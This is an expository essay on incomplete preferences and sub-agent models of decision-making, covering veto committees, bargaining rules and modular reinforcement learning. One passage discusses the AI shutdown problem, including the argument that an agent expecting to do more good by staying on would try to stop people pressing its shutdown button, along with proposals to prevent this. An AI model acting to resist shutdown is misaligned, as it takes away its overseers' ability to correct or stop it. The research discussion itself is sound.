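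Let A be the landscape as it is, A+ the cleaned landscape and B the portrait. If she ranked A and B equally, she would prefer anything better than A to B, including A+. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so she doesn't rank A and B equally. This argument, called the small-improvement test, can also apply to more serious choices. A patient may have no preference between a treatment that offers twenty years at 70 per cent of full quality of life and one that offers fifteen years at 90 per cent, and adding a week to the first is unlikely to change that.

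A sceptic could say that the woman has a complete ranking but can't detect small differences in it. Perhaps she likes the cleaned landscape very slightly more than the portrait without being able to tell. The test can't rule this out, because she would give the same answers either way. But the explanation is less plausible when the difference is large, for example if the patient stays undecided when we add a whole year to the first treatment.

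No single utility function fits the woman's preferences. If we treat "no preference" as "equal utility", A and A+ must both equal B, and so they must equal each other. Two functions are enough:

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned landscape (A+) | 2 | 1 |
| Landscape (A) | 1 | 0 |
| Portrait (B) | 0 | 2 |

She prefers one option to another if and only if neither function ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. Both functions rank A+ above A, so she prefers A+. The first function ranks the portrait below both landscapes and the second ranks it above both, so she has no preference between the portrait and either landscape.

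The same rule applies to gambles. A coin toss between A+ and B has an expected utility of 1 on the first function and 1.5 on the second, while A has a utility of 1 on the first and 0 on the second. So she prefers the toss to A, even though she might win the portrait, which she doesn't rank against A.

### What the set of functions represents

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that we can always find a set of functions like this for preferences that are orderly enough. Suppose a person's preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity, but may leave some pairs unranked. Then there is a set *U* of utility functions such that, for any lotteries *p* and *q*,

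she ranks *p* at least as high as *q* if and only if E_*p*(*u*) ≥ E_*q*(*u*) for every *u* in *U*,

where E_*p*(*u*) is the expected value of *u* in lottery *p*. Conversely, any preferences that we can represent in this way meet the conditions. (The possible prizes must form what mathematicians call a compact space, as any finite list does.) If her preferences are also complete, one function is enough, and we are back with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. They had suggested in 1944 that utility without completeness would be a many-dimensional vector, but they didn't work the idea out.

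In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann had instead looked for one function that agrees with all of a person's preferences and also ranks the pairs they leave unranked. The average of the two functions in the table does this for the woman. It gives A+ 1.5, B 1 and A 0.5, so it puts A+ above A, as she does. But it also puts the portrait between the two landscapes, which she doesn't do, and the average alone doesn't show which pairs she leaves unranked.

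We can also add the average to the table as a third column without changing any of her preferences, because whenever the first two functions rank one lottery at least as high as another, so does their average. The theorem fixes the set of functions only up to additions and rescalings of this kind. If every function in the set belonged to a sub-agent, the woman would have two sub-agents or three depending on how we wrote her preferences down. We could insist on the shortest list, but we would still need a reason to think its functions correspond to parts of her.

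The sub-agents sometimes correspond to actual evaluators. In a 2002 manuscript of their paper, the three economists mention coalitions in which each member has a utility function and the coalition prefers only what suits every member. They also mention a single person who is occasionally indecisive. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, gives three sources of incompleteness, of which only the third involves more than one evaluator: we may have only partial information about someone's preferences, the person may have limited powers of discrimination, or several decision makers may disagree.

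Gaps can come from beliefs even when there is no conflict between desires. Nau describes models with one utility function and a set of probability distributions. For example, a farmer who values money at face value may say only that the chance of rain is between 30 and 60 per cent. A ticket that pays £10 if it rains is then worth between £3 and £6 to him, so he doesn't rank it against £4 in cash.

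### A committee with vetoes

We can learn from the theorem which options the woman prefers, but not what she will do when she has no preference. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, proposed an answer after wondering what utility function the world's financial markets maximise. He argued in a 2019 post, "Why Subagents?", that they don't maximise one, as he recalls in *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell 2023).

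His example in the earlier post is an agent that prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. It won't trade pepperoni alone for mushroom alone, or the reverse, whereas an indifferent agent would swap them back and forth as long as swapping was free.

Wentworth points out that a committee of two would behave the same way. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Any change needs the consent of both. They will add a missing topping, since one gains and the other doesn't mind, but one of them will always veto replacing pepperoni with mushrooms or the reverse. No series of swaps can leave them with something they like less than what they started with, because they never accept a swap that makes either worse off.

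Wentworth argues that some committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The minimum number of members is called the order dimension of the preferences, and it is two in the pizza example. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

He uses this to explain choices that depend on the past. Suppose a traveler prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. We can treat New York after Washington and New York after Philadelphia as two different states. Since the traveler can't get directly from one to the other, he has no preference between them, and a veto committee can represent the resulting preferences.

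In a market, how much wealth each trader has depends on the past. If some traders love wine and others love bread, the group will hold more wine when the wine lovers have done well than when the bread lovers have, even if prices end up the same. The traders won't all agree to move from one distribution of wealth to the other, because somebody would lose. So the market stays where it is, like the agent with its pizza. The market has no single utility function, yet nobody can profit by leading it through a cycle of trades, because no trader agrees to a loss.

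Wentworth thought the committee provided a theoretical basis for the idea that people contain sub-agents that negotiate with one another. A reader of the post objected that people who talk about sub-agents in the mind mean something more substantial than that the mind's preferences are incomplete and free of cycles. He also worried that if we could represent everything as a committee, doing so would tell us little.

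Wentworth replied that most systems can't be represented in this way, because the absence of cycles is a severe restriction. He compared it to static electric fields, where moving an electron between two points takes the same energy by every route. Most fields we could write down lack this property. He also accepted that behaving like a committee is different from being built as one, but he conjectured that creatures that behave this way will usually have evolved as committees. If evolution changes the members of a veto committee, the result is another committee that doesn't waste resources by going in circles, whereas a random change to some other design would probably produce a creature that does.

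The reply about cycles depends on how finely we divide states. If New York after Philadelphia is a different state from New York after Washington, we could also say that a traveller reaches a new state on each lap of a circular route. Someone who paid to go round for ever would then have no cyclic preferences. The restriction therefore rules out behaviour only if there is a limit to how finely we can divide states.

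The conjecture about evolution seems weaker. A creature with one utility function doesn't go in circles either, so the argument is no reason to expect several sub-agents instead of one. Other readers noted that a creature might have gaps in its preferences because it lacks information or can't do enough computation. The committee is a good description of how some systems behave, but that behaviour is poor evidence that they contain sub-agents.

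### An agreement made in advance

Wentworth later decided that veto committees do lose something. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, persuaded him that the members would do better if they made contracts with one another. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell develop this argument with another pizza example. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Lorell likes anchovy most and Wentworth likes it least. So they would agree to replace mushroom with pepperoni, but not to replace mushroom with anchovy or anchovy with pepperoni.

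This is the pattern in the small-improvement test, with pepperoni as A+, mushroom as A and anchovy as B. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness and argue that wherever it occurs, both members can gain by giving up some of their vetoes in advance.

Two curators, Mia and Noor, share an office and must both agree to any change of painting. Mia has the first function in the table and Noor has the second. Tomorrow the museum will toss a coin to decide whether to give them the landscape or the portrait. If they get the landscape, the museum will offer to swap the landscape for the portrait. If they get the portrait, it will offer to swap the portrait for the cleaned landscape.

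Mia would veto the first swap, which would lower her utility from 1 to 0, and Noor would veto the second, which would lower hers from 2 to 1. If both keep their vetoes, they have an equal chance of ending up with the landscape or the portrait. Mia's expected utility is then ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and Noor's is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1.

Now suppose that before the toss they both promise not to use their vetoes. They will end up with the portrait if the coin gives them the landscape, and with the cleaned landscape if it gives them the portrait. Mia's expected utility rises to ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, and Noor's rises to ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. The chance of the portrait is still a half, but otherwise they now get the cleaned landscape, which both prefer to the uncleaned one. Each gains on her own scale, so we don't need a common unit for their utilities to see that both are better off.

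The promise doesn't always benefit both of them. Suppose the museum is three times as likely to give them the portrait as the landscape. With both vetoes in place, Mia expects 0.25 and Noor expects 1.5. If they give up both vetoes, Mia expects 1.5, but Noor would refuse because she usually has to part with the portrait and so expects only 1.25.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this problem by randomising the agreement. Mia gives up her veto for certain, and Noor gives up hers with probability 1/3. The chance that they exchange the portrait for the cleaned landscape is then 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, the same as the chance that they exchange the landscape for the portrait. They end up with the portrait three quarters of the time, as they would have without the agreement, and with the cleaned landscape the rest of the time. Mia now expects 0.5 and Noor 1.75, so each gains 0.25.

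The agreement also changes which swaps the curators accept, and this removes the small-improvement pattern. If both have given up their vetoes, they will swap A for B and B for A+, so together they rank A+ first, B second and A last. If Noor has kept her veto, they will swap A for B or A+ but won't swap B for A+. A single utility function can represent this too, by giving A+ and B the same number and A a lower one.

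Wentworth and Lorell argue that this will happen generally. As long as the pattern remains somewhere in a committee's preferences, the members can make another beneficial agreement. Once the pattern is gone, an unranked pair behaves like a tie. Suppose X is unranked against Y and Y is unranked against Z. If X were better than Z, we would have the pattern again, with Y unranked against both. So X and Z must be unranked too. We can therefore sort the options into groups, with no preferences inside a group and every option in one group above every option in the next. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function.

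If this is right, a committee of sub-agents is unstable and tends to turn into a single maximiser. The argument doesn't determine which utility function the members will arrive at, because they may have to bargain over how to share the gains. Wentworth and Lorell also use it to challenge economists who deny that real markets act like a single maximiser. If the traders haven't made all the agreements that would benefit them, somebody could earn a fee by arranging the rest.

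Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and list several gaps in it. The members of their committee ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they make the contract, which is odd unless, perhaps, a designer or natural selection looks ahead for them. People who think ahead might accept mushroom in the hope of swapping it for something better, and the value of holding mushroom would then change as time ran out. The members also need to agree about which offers are likely. If Mia thinks the portrait will usually come first and Noor thinks the landscape will, no probability may suit both, although they might then gain by betting with each other.

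The members must also be able to make binding promises, because once the museum has delivered the portrait, Noor would rather keep her veto than do what she promised.

### Avoiding losses with gaps intact

In *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley had already argued that no theorem establishes that agents must maximise expected utility or lose out, although people often cite theorems as if they did. In particular, the veto rule is only one way of acting on incomplete preferences.

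Two sequences of offers show how the obvious rules can fail. Suppose the woman has the uncleaned landscape and can swap it for the portrait, and then the portrait for the cleaned landscape. If she follows the veto rule, she refuses the first swap and keeps the uncleaned landscape, even though she could have had the cleaned one. Now suppose she starts with the cleaned landscape and can swap it for the portrait, and then the portrait for the uncleaned landscape. Under the veto rule, she refuses the first swap and keeps the cleaned landscape. But if she chose freely whenever she had no preference, she might accept both swaps and end up with a worse version of the painting she began with.

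Thornley proposes that she never choose anything she ranks below an option she has already turned down. If she gives up the cleaned landscape for the portrait, she must then refuse the uncleaned landscape. The rule never requires her to act against a preference, since she doesn't prefer the uncleaned landscape to the portrait. She also has to look ahead to avoid missing the improvement in the first sequence.

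The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the completeness axiom in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with the kind of argument people usually give for transitivity. In reply to Thornley, Gustafsson says the woman has no reason to refuse the uncleaned landscape when the dealer finally offers it, because the cleaned one is no longer available and neither remaining option is better than the other. He thinks what she could have chosen earlier shouldn't concern her now.

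This is a serious objection to Thornley's policy as an account of what is rational at each step, but the policy still prevents the loss. Someone who remembers what she has given up, and acts on that memory, will not end up with the uncleaned landscape. Thornley needs only one workable policy to refute the claim that anyone with incomplete preferences will sometimes choose badly by her own standards.

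Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a more general result using a rule for choosing among whole plans, which he calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent considers the plans that are acceptable to her at the time, and chooses any that no other such plan has previously beaten. He proves that an agent who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when she is uncertain about what will happen.

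We can apply the rule to the curators' problem by supposing that one woman has both of their functions and faces the original fair coin toss. She has four plans:

| Swaps she accepts | Possible results | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A or B | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | B or A+ | 1 | 1.5 |
| Only A for B | B | 0 | 2 |
| Only B for A+ | A or A+ | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Accepting both swaps scores higher than accepting neither on both utility functions, so Petersen's rule excludes accepting neither, which is the plan the veto rule would produce. None of the other three plans is better than another, so she can choose any of them. She avoids the loss that Wentworth and Lorell identified, and she doesn't first have to decide how the portrait compares with the landscapes.

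The case where the portrait is three times as likely is less favourable to her. Accepting neither swap then gives 0.25 and 1.5 on the two functions, and none of the other three plans is at least as good on both. Only the randomised plan beats it, so Petersen's rule excludes accepting neither swap only if she counts randomised plans among her options. Wentworth and Lorell are right that randomising can produce gains an agent would otherwise miss, but she can get them by planning, without first completing her preferences.

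### Whether the gaps last

In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth objects that the rule only makes the agent complete her preferences at the start. Once she has chosen a plan, she acts as if her preferences were complete. The table supports his objection. A woman who accepts both swaps acts as if she ranked A+ above B and B above A. If she would swap A for B but not B for A+, she acts as if she ranked B first. If she would swap B for A+ but not A for B, she acts as if she ranked B last. The only plan that doesn't match a complete ranking with A+ above A is to refuse both swaps, which Petersen's rule excludes.

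Petersen answers that choosing one acceptable option doesn't show that the others were unacceptable. A mule that can't compare hay with water may start walking towards the hay, and we can then predict where it will end up. But the mule didn't have to choose the hay, and it might choose the water next time.

He adds that no complete ranking predicts what the woman will do in general. Suppose she sometimes chooses the portrait and sometimes the cleaned landscape, and we conclude that she ranks them equally. If the dealer then puts the portrait in a better frame, we should expect her always to choose it over the cleaned landscape. She may not, because her preferences have a gap where we thought there was a tie. So the small-improvement test can use her behaviour to reveal gaps in her preferences, if we can watch her make more than one choice.

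Her past choices can still limit her later ones if she receives offers she hadn't foreseen. Suppose she turns down the cleaned landscape for the portrait, and the dealer then unexpectedly offers her the uncleaned landscape. She has to refuse it, as if she preferred the portrait. Petersen calls this trammelling and shows that it has a limit. Suppose all landscapes are comparable with one another, and so are all portraits, but no landscape is comparable with any portrait. If no chance events intervene, her past choices can't force her to take the best landscape over the best portrait, or the reverse.

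Wentworth and Petersen were also arguing about a practical proposal from Thornley. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that Thornley proved that, under assumptions such as transitive preferences, an AI agent will act on its preferences about whether people press its shutdown button. An agent that expects to do more good by staying on would therefore try to stop people from pressing it. Thornley proposed giving agents no preference between outcomes in which people press the button at different times, so that the agents would have no reason to interfere with it.

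Wentworth restated this proposal as a committee of two, in which one member prefers that people press the button and the other prefers that they don't. He feared that they would trade as the curators did. The agent would then sometimes cause people to press the button and sometimes prevent them, depending on which member had more to gain. Petersen replied, correctly, that an agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't have to contain sub-agents to make such deals. But as another reader pointed out, an agent without sub-agents could make the same trade-offs itself if they served its preferences as a whole. Petersen relied on further conditions in Thornley's proposal to keep the agent from interfering with the button, and said he hadn't yet formally worked out how they would combine with his own rule.

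In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give a different reason to care about gaps in preferences. Developers train language models on the preferences of people who compare pairs of answers. These people usually have to pick one answer even if they can't compare the two, so they may choose at random and reverse their choice when they see the same pair again. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system that assumes such a person's preferences are complete will then model her as less than fully rational. They conclude that such systems should allow for incomplete preferences. For the shutdown problem, however, they propose giving the instruction to shut down absolute priority over every other task, instead of leaving a gap.

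A forum post, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026), casts doubt on how much depends on completion. A utility function can rank whole histories, including what the agent did along the way, and not just the resources it ends up with. So even if a committee settled on one function, that function could rank every history in which the agent interferes with its button below every history in which it doesn't. If Wentworth and Lorell's argument succeeds, it shows that the members will come to share a complete ranking, but it doesn't limit what that ranking can be about.

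## How sub-agents with different utility functions settle on one action

A person or machine with several sub-agents has only one body, so some procedure, which we can call the arbitrator, must turn their evaluations into a single action. In a veto committee, the arbitrator follows a simple rule, leaving things as they are unless every member accepts a change. Economists and computer scientists have studied other rules that pick an action even when the sub-agents want different ones.

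Suppose a simulated rabbit has one sub-agent that cares only about food and another that cares only about safety. The rabbit has three possible actions:

| | Food sub-agent | Safety sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| A: feed in the open field | 10 | 0 |
| B: feed along the hedge | 6 | 5 |
| C: stay in the burrow | 0 | 9 |

### Adding, obeying the biggest loser, and bargaining

The simplest arbitrator adds the two numbers. The field gets 10, the hedge 11 and the burrow 9, so the rabbit goes to the hedge.

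*Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1997) proposed W-learning, a rule under which a creature obeys the sub-agent that would lose most if it were overruled. Each sub-agent suggests its favourite action and attaches a weight, W, equal to the loss it expects if the creature obeys another sub-agent. The food sub-agent suggests the field and would lose 10 if the rabbit stayed in the burrow. The safety sub-agent suggests the burrow and would lose 9 if the rabbit went to the field. Since 10 is more than 9, the rabbit goes to the field. The hedge is never an option because neither sub-agent suggests it, even though each would lose only 4 there.

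When the sub-agents share a list of actions, Humphrys prefers to search the whole list for the action that minimizes the largest loss, which picks the hedge. W-learning is for sub-agents that can't predict how one another's actions will affect them and have to find out by being overruled.

John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining starts from what happens if the parties fail to agree, which later writers call the disagreement point. Suppose our rabbit would then dither in the open without eating, and that this is worth 0 to both sub-agents. For each option, Nash's rule multiplies the sub-agents' gains over the disagreement point, then picks the option with the largest product. The field and the burrow both get 0 and the hedge gets 6 × 5 = 30, so the rule picks the hedge.

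Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions, provided the parties can also agree on lotteries. It never picks an outcome if another is better for one party and no worse for the other. It treats parties in symmetrical positions alike. Its choice doesn't change if we rescale someone's utilities or remove options it didn't pick.

### Tripling one sub-agent's numbers

The safety sub-agent's values for the field, hedge and burrow are 0, 5 and 9. If we triple them to 0, 15 and 27, they still represent the same preferences. But the sub-agents' values now sum to 10, 21 and 27, so an arbitrator that adds them will send the rabbit to the burrow. W-learning will too, because the safety sub-agent would now lose 27 if the rabbit went to the field.

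| Rule | Original numbers | Safety values tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | Hedge | Burrow |
| W-learning | Field | Burrow |
| Smallest worst loss | Hedge | Burrow |
| Largest Nash product | Hedge | Hedge |

The first three rules compare amounts of one sub-agent's utility with amounts of the other's, so they need a common unit, which Ann and Ben's utilities lacked. Without one, the rabbit's action depends on the arbitrary scales we choose for its sub-agents' utilities. Nash's rule compares proportional changes in their gains, which are the same on any scale. Moving from the hedge to the field increases the food sub-agent's gain by two thirds and removes all of the safety sub-agent's gain.

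Nash's rule gets its extra information from the disagreement point. If the rabbit went to the field whenever its sub-agents failed to agree, the disagreement point would be (10, 0). The food sub-agent would have no reason to accept anything else, so the rule would pick the field. Two companies usually have some idea of what will happen if their talks fail. It is much less clear what would happen if the parts of a person failed to agree, so the rule may be hard to apply to one mind.

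In a machine, the numbers may have a meaning because the designer chose them. The designer can then give a sub-agent more influence by tripling its rewards. Humphrys points out that this is crude, since it raises the sub-agent's values in every situation, not just where the designer wants it to win.

Humphrys also argues against adding up the sub-agents' values. Suppose an action is worth 10 to one sub-agent and 3 to each of six others, while the alternative is worth 0 to the one and 5 to each of the six. The totals are 28 and 30, so adding favours the alternative, but W-learning chooses the first action because the one sub-agent would lose 10 without it. Humphrys thinks this is right because such a large loss probably means that the sub-agent won't get another chance. He admits that W-learning can also let one sub-agent save itself by causing disaster for three others, but he expects this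 to be rare because sub-agents will usually face their crises at different times.

Humphrys tested several rules on a simulated house robot with eight sub-agents. The best solution he found with a single learner scored 6.3, and a hand-written program scored 8.6. Versions of W-learning scored between 13.4 and 18.2, and obeying whichever sub-agent put the highest value on its own suggestion scored 15.3. Competing sub-agents therefore did better than one learner on this task. But Humphrys didn't test adding up the sub-agents' values, so his results don't show that obeying the sub-agent with the most to lose is better than adding.

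### Sub-agents that learn their values

The rabbit's sub-agents could learn their numbers by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a system receives numerical rewards and learns which actions bring more of them. The Q-value of an action in a given situation is the total reward the learner expects if it takes that action and then carries on. (Rewards further in the future usually count for less, but we can ignore that here.)

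Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave every sub-agent its own reward function and learning process. Each sub-agent reports its Q-values for the available actions to an arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest total. The arbitrator can therefore choose a compromise that no sub-agent would have recommended, such as the hedge, which it couldn't do if the sub-agents only recommended actions.

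But a Q-value depends on later choices, and a sub-agent may be wrong about who will make them. Suppose the rabbit can either go to the hedge now or walk to a gate, from which it can reach only the field or the burrow. The most common learning method, Q-learning, estimates the value of an action as

*r* + max_*b* Q(*y*, *b*),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *y* is the next situation and *b* ranges over the actions available there. In other words, the learner assumes that it will make the best next choice by its own standards. The food sub-agent therefore values the gate at 10, because it expects to go on to the field. The safety sub-agent values the gate at 9, because it expects to go on to the burrow. The total is 19, which is more than the hedge's 11, so the rabbit walks to the gate. Once there, the arbitrator compares 10 for the field with 9 for the burrow and picks the field. The rabbit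 ends up with a total of 10 when it could have had 11.

Each sub-agent's report would be accurate if that sub-agent were in control at the gate. They can't both be in control, so adding the reports counts two incompatible futures. Adding the sub-agents' separate maximums gives a total at least as high as any single action can achieve, and higher unless one action is best for all of them.

Another method, Sarsa, estimates an action's value using the next action the system actually takes instead of the best one. After the rabbit has gone through the gate and into the field, the food sub-agent learns that the gate is worth 10 and the safety sub-agent learns that it is worth 0. The gate's total is now 10, so the arbitrator chooses the hedge.

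This works in general because the expected total of several rewards is the sum of their expected values. If every sub-agent learns the reward to expect under the whole system's policy, adding their Q-values gives the Q-value of the combined reward under that policy. The arbitrator then acts like a single Sarsa learner whose reward is the sum. If such a learner explores enough and gradually stops exploring, it settles on the best policy. Russell and Zimdars found that Sarsa sub-agents reach this policy and Q-learning sub-agents fall short. The policy is best for the sum of the rewards, so their result doesn't show whether the rewards should be added.

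### Modular systems since then

Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, list uses of such systems in scheduling eye movements, controlling robots and planning maintenance in the petroleum industry. One advantage is that each sub-agent, or module, can ignore most of the world. On a grid of 25 squares, a rabbit, a wolf and some food can be arranged in 15,625 ways. A module that avoids the wolf needs to track only the rabbit and the wolf, which can be arranged in 625 ways. The same number applies to a module that finds food, since it can ignore the wolf.

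Simpkins and Isbell wanted programmers to be able to combine modules written by different people, and therefore with different reward scales. In their simulation, a rabbit had to find food and avoid a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf-avoiding module's rewards by ten, a system that added the modules' Q-values did noticeably worse. They then built an arbitrator, Arbi-Q, that has its own reward and learns which module to follow in each situation. Arbi-Q did about as well as the adding system had with matched scales, and the change of scale didn't affect it.

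Their arbitrator had an advantage in this comparison because its reward was the same score they used to judge both systems. The experiment shows that Arbi-Q works with mismatched scales, but not that it finds better compromises. It always carries out the chosen module's favourite action, so it could never send our rabbit to the hedge.

A designer can also avoid a common scale by ranking the sub-agents. In *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), lower-ranked tasks can influence the choice only among actions that meet the constraints set by higher-ranked ones. Suppose our rabbit puts food first and accepts any action within 4 of the best food value. The field and the hedge qualify, and the safety sub-agent picks the hedge, even if its numbers are tripled. But the designer has to decide which sub-agent comes first and how far below its best value an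 action can fall. With a limit of 3, the rabbit would go to the field.

AIhub's *Decentralized reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a society of simple agents that trade with one another for the right to act. The researchers proved that suitable incentives lead such a society to optimise a collective objective, which the designer chooses in advance. The rabbit's problem is different because its sub-agents have no collective objective until something combines their values.

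### Harsanyi's theorem and its weights

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, a group must add. We can apply his theorem to a person with sub-agents by assuming the following:

- Each sub-agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- So do the preferences of the whole person.
- Whenever all the sub-agents are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the person.
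- The sub-agents and the person agree on the probabilities.

It follows that the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the sub-agents' functions, plus a constant:

U(*o*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*o*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*o*) + *c*.

If the person also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one sub-agent does and none prefers the reverse, the sub-agents' weights can all be positive.

Nash's product violates the second assumption if we use it to rank lotteries. A coin toss between the field and the burrow is worth 5 to the food sub-agent and 4.5 to the safety sub-agent, which gives a product of 22.5. The field and the burrow each have a product of 0. The rule therefore ranks the toss above two options it ranks equally, which the independence axiom forbids.

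Harsanyi's theorem fixes the form of the function but not the weights, and the weights can determine which action the rabbit takes. If the food sub-agent has a weight of 1 and the safety sub-agent has a weight of *w*, the field scores 10, the hedge 6 + 5*w* and the burrow 9*w*. The rabbit goes to the field if *w* is below 0.8, to the hedge if it is between 0.8 and 1.5, and to the burrow if it is above 1.5. When we tripled the safety values, we could have kept the rabbit at the hedge by reducing *w* from 1 to 1/3. So a weighted sum can avoid depending on arbitrary scales, but only if something adjusts the weights when the scales change.

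### Arrow's theorem within one mind

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, applies to groups whose members provide only rankings. Suppose a woman ranks three flats by rent, light and quiet:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | X | Y | Z |
| Light | Y | Z | X |
| Quiet | Z | X | Y |

If she lets the majority of her criteria decide, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so she has no best flat. Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule turns every possible set of rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive ranking. Suppose also that it puts one option above another whenever all the rankings do, and that its ordering of any two options depends only on how each ranking orders those two. Then the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one criterion always prevails over the others.

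Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to an individual in 1986, in an essay named after Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls. Gregory Kavka argued in 1991 that choosing for oneself may be just as problematic as choosing for a group. The argument holds only if the person's points of view provide just rankings, or at least no strengths of preference that she can compare across them, and if her overall ranking must be complete.

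Both assumptions are easier to reject for a person than for a society. The woman can ask herself how much more rent she would pay for a sunnier flat, and use the answer to compare the two criteria. Edmonds suggests that people can't answer such questions about income and love. If the woman can't answer hers, she can leave some pairs of flats unranked. Arrow's theorem is a problem only for someone who can't compare their criteria but must still rank every option.

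Simpkins and Isbell report a 2006 version of the theorem for modules, by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas. The modules output numbers instead of rankings, but rescaling those numbers must not change the arbitrator's choice. With three or more actions, no arbitrator can satisfy this condition along with the others. Adding the numbers violates it, as we saw. Nash's rule satisfies it but makes the comparison between two actions depend on a third possibility, disagreement. If disagreement were worth 5 to the food sub-agent and −10 to the safety sub-agent, the product of their gains would be 5 × 10 = 50 for the field and only 1 × 15 = 15 for the hedge. Simpkins and Isbell accept a dictator, treating their arbitrator as a special module whose preference always decides the action.

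### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks Harsanyi's weighted sum is the wrong model of how sub-agents combine. In 2025 he proposed a theory of "coalitional agency", in which intelligent agents consist of sub-agents that cooperate and compete, and that may have sub-agents of their own.

In one of Ngo's examples, two agents, here called Kim and Raj, each value cake in proportion to how much they get. If they merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it will give all the cake to whoever has the greater weight. If the weights are equal, it won't care how the cake is divided, and a tiny incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them. Kim and Raj might prefer to toss a coin, but an expected utility maximiser can't prefer the toss to both of its results. They also can't add a concern for fairness, because a weighted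 sum includes only what they already valued.

Ngo also worries that sub-agents could lie. If our safety sub-agent tripled its numbers, an adding arbitrator would choose an option worth 9 to it instead of 5. Tripling has no effect under Nash's rule, but some other lies do. If lotteries are available and the safety sub-agent claims that the hedge is worth 4 to it instead of 5, the rule picks a 90 per cent chance of the hedge and a 10 per cent chance of the burrow. That lottery is really worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.4 to the sub-agent.

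He therefore suggests that sub-agents should bargain over procedures instead of outcomes, and adopt incentive-compatible procedures, which each participant does best by following honestly. One example is dividing a cake by "I cut, you choose." For a whole mind, he suggests using prediction markets to settle beliefs, auctions to choose plans and votes to settle goals. Each vote would follow one ballot picked at random, and Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it because the result depends on chance.

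Suppose the rabbit's two sub-agents each cast one ballot in this vote. If both vote for their favourites, the rabbit is equally likely to go to the field or the burrow, which is worth 5 on average to the food sub-agent and 4.5 to the safety sub-agent. Both would do better if they agreed to vote for the hedge. But if the safety sub-agent votes for the hedge, the food sub-agent can break the agreement and get ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 on average instead of 6. The safety sub-agent could gain in a similar way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so like the two curators, they need a binding agreement.

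Some readers defended the weighted sum. One pointed out that if Kim and Raj value cake in proportion to its amount, they should both welcome a merged agent that gives all the cake to whichever of them it can feed more cheaply. Suppose their budget will buy 24 cakes for one of them or 12 for the other, and they don't yet know who will be cheaper to feed, but the odds are equal. Splitting the budget gives each of them either 12 cakes or 6, an average of 9. Spending it all on the cheaper one gives each of them either 24 or none, an average of 12. Ngo replied that they would then have a reason to lie about their costs, and that whoever learned they would get no cake would have a reason to back out.

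Another reader argued that two agents who merge should choose an arrangement that neither can improve on without making the other worse off, and that the merged agent will then maximise expected utility, perhaps after a coin toss to decide what to maximise. Ngo replied that a married couple could avoid all inconsistent decisions by making one of them a dictator who promised to consider the other's interests, but that neither would trust the other enough. So each keeps some power, even though their decisions sometimes clash as a result.

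These replies and Ngo's answers are partly about different situations. The weighted sum is hard to improve on if the parties can verify one another's values and make binding agreements. Ngo asks what they should do if they can't. The rabbit's vote shows that honest procedures have a drawback, since without a binding agreement both sub-agents get less than they would at the hedge.

One objection to this definition is that we can make any procedure incentive-compatible by building the participants' strategies into it. If the safety sub-agent would have reported 4 when the truth was 5, a new procedure could take its truthful report of 5 and enter 4 on its behalf. The sub-agent would then have no reason to lie, but the rabbit would behave just as before. Incentive compatibility therefore can't be what makes a group of sub-agents into a single agent.

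Cole, a critic, rejected the stronger claim that all agents are coalitions, because simple chess programs search for good moves using a fixed measure of how good a position is and have no sub-agents. He also thought that a close enough coalition stops looking like one, just as most people mistake a Portuguese man o' war, which is a colony of small organisms, for a single jellyfish. Ngo accepted that the division into sub-agents must end in parts that do something as simple as picking up a cup. But he still expects coalitions to be the better model for agents that can't plan for everything, because a part that can't follow a clever plan may be able to warn that such plans usually fail.

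### When every member gains

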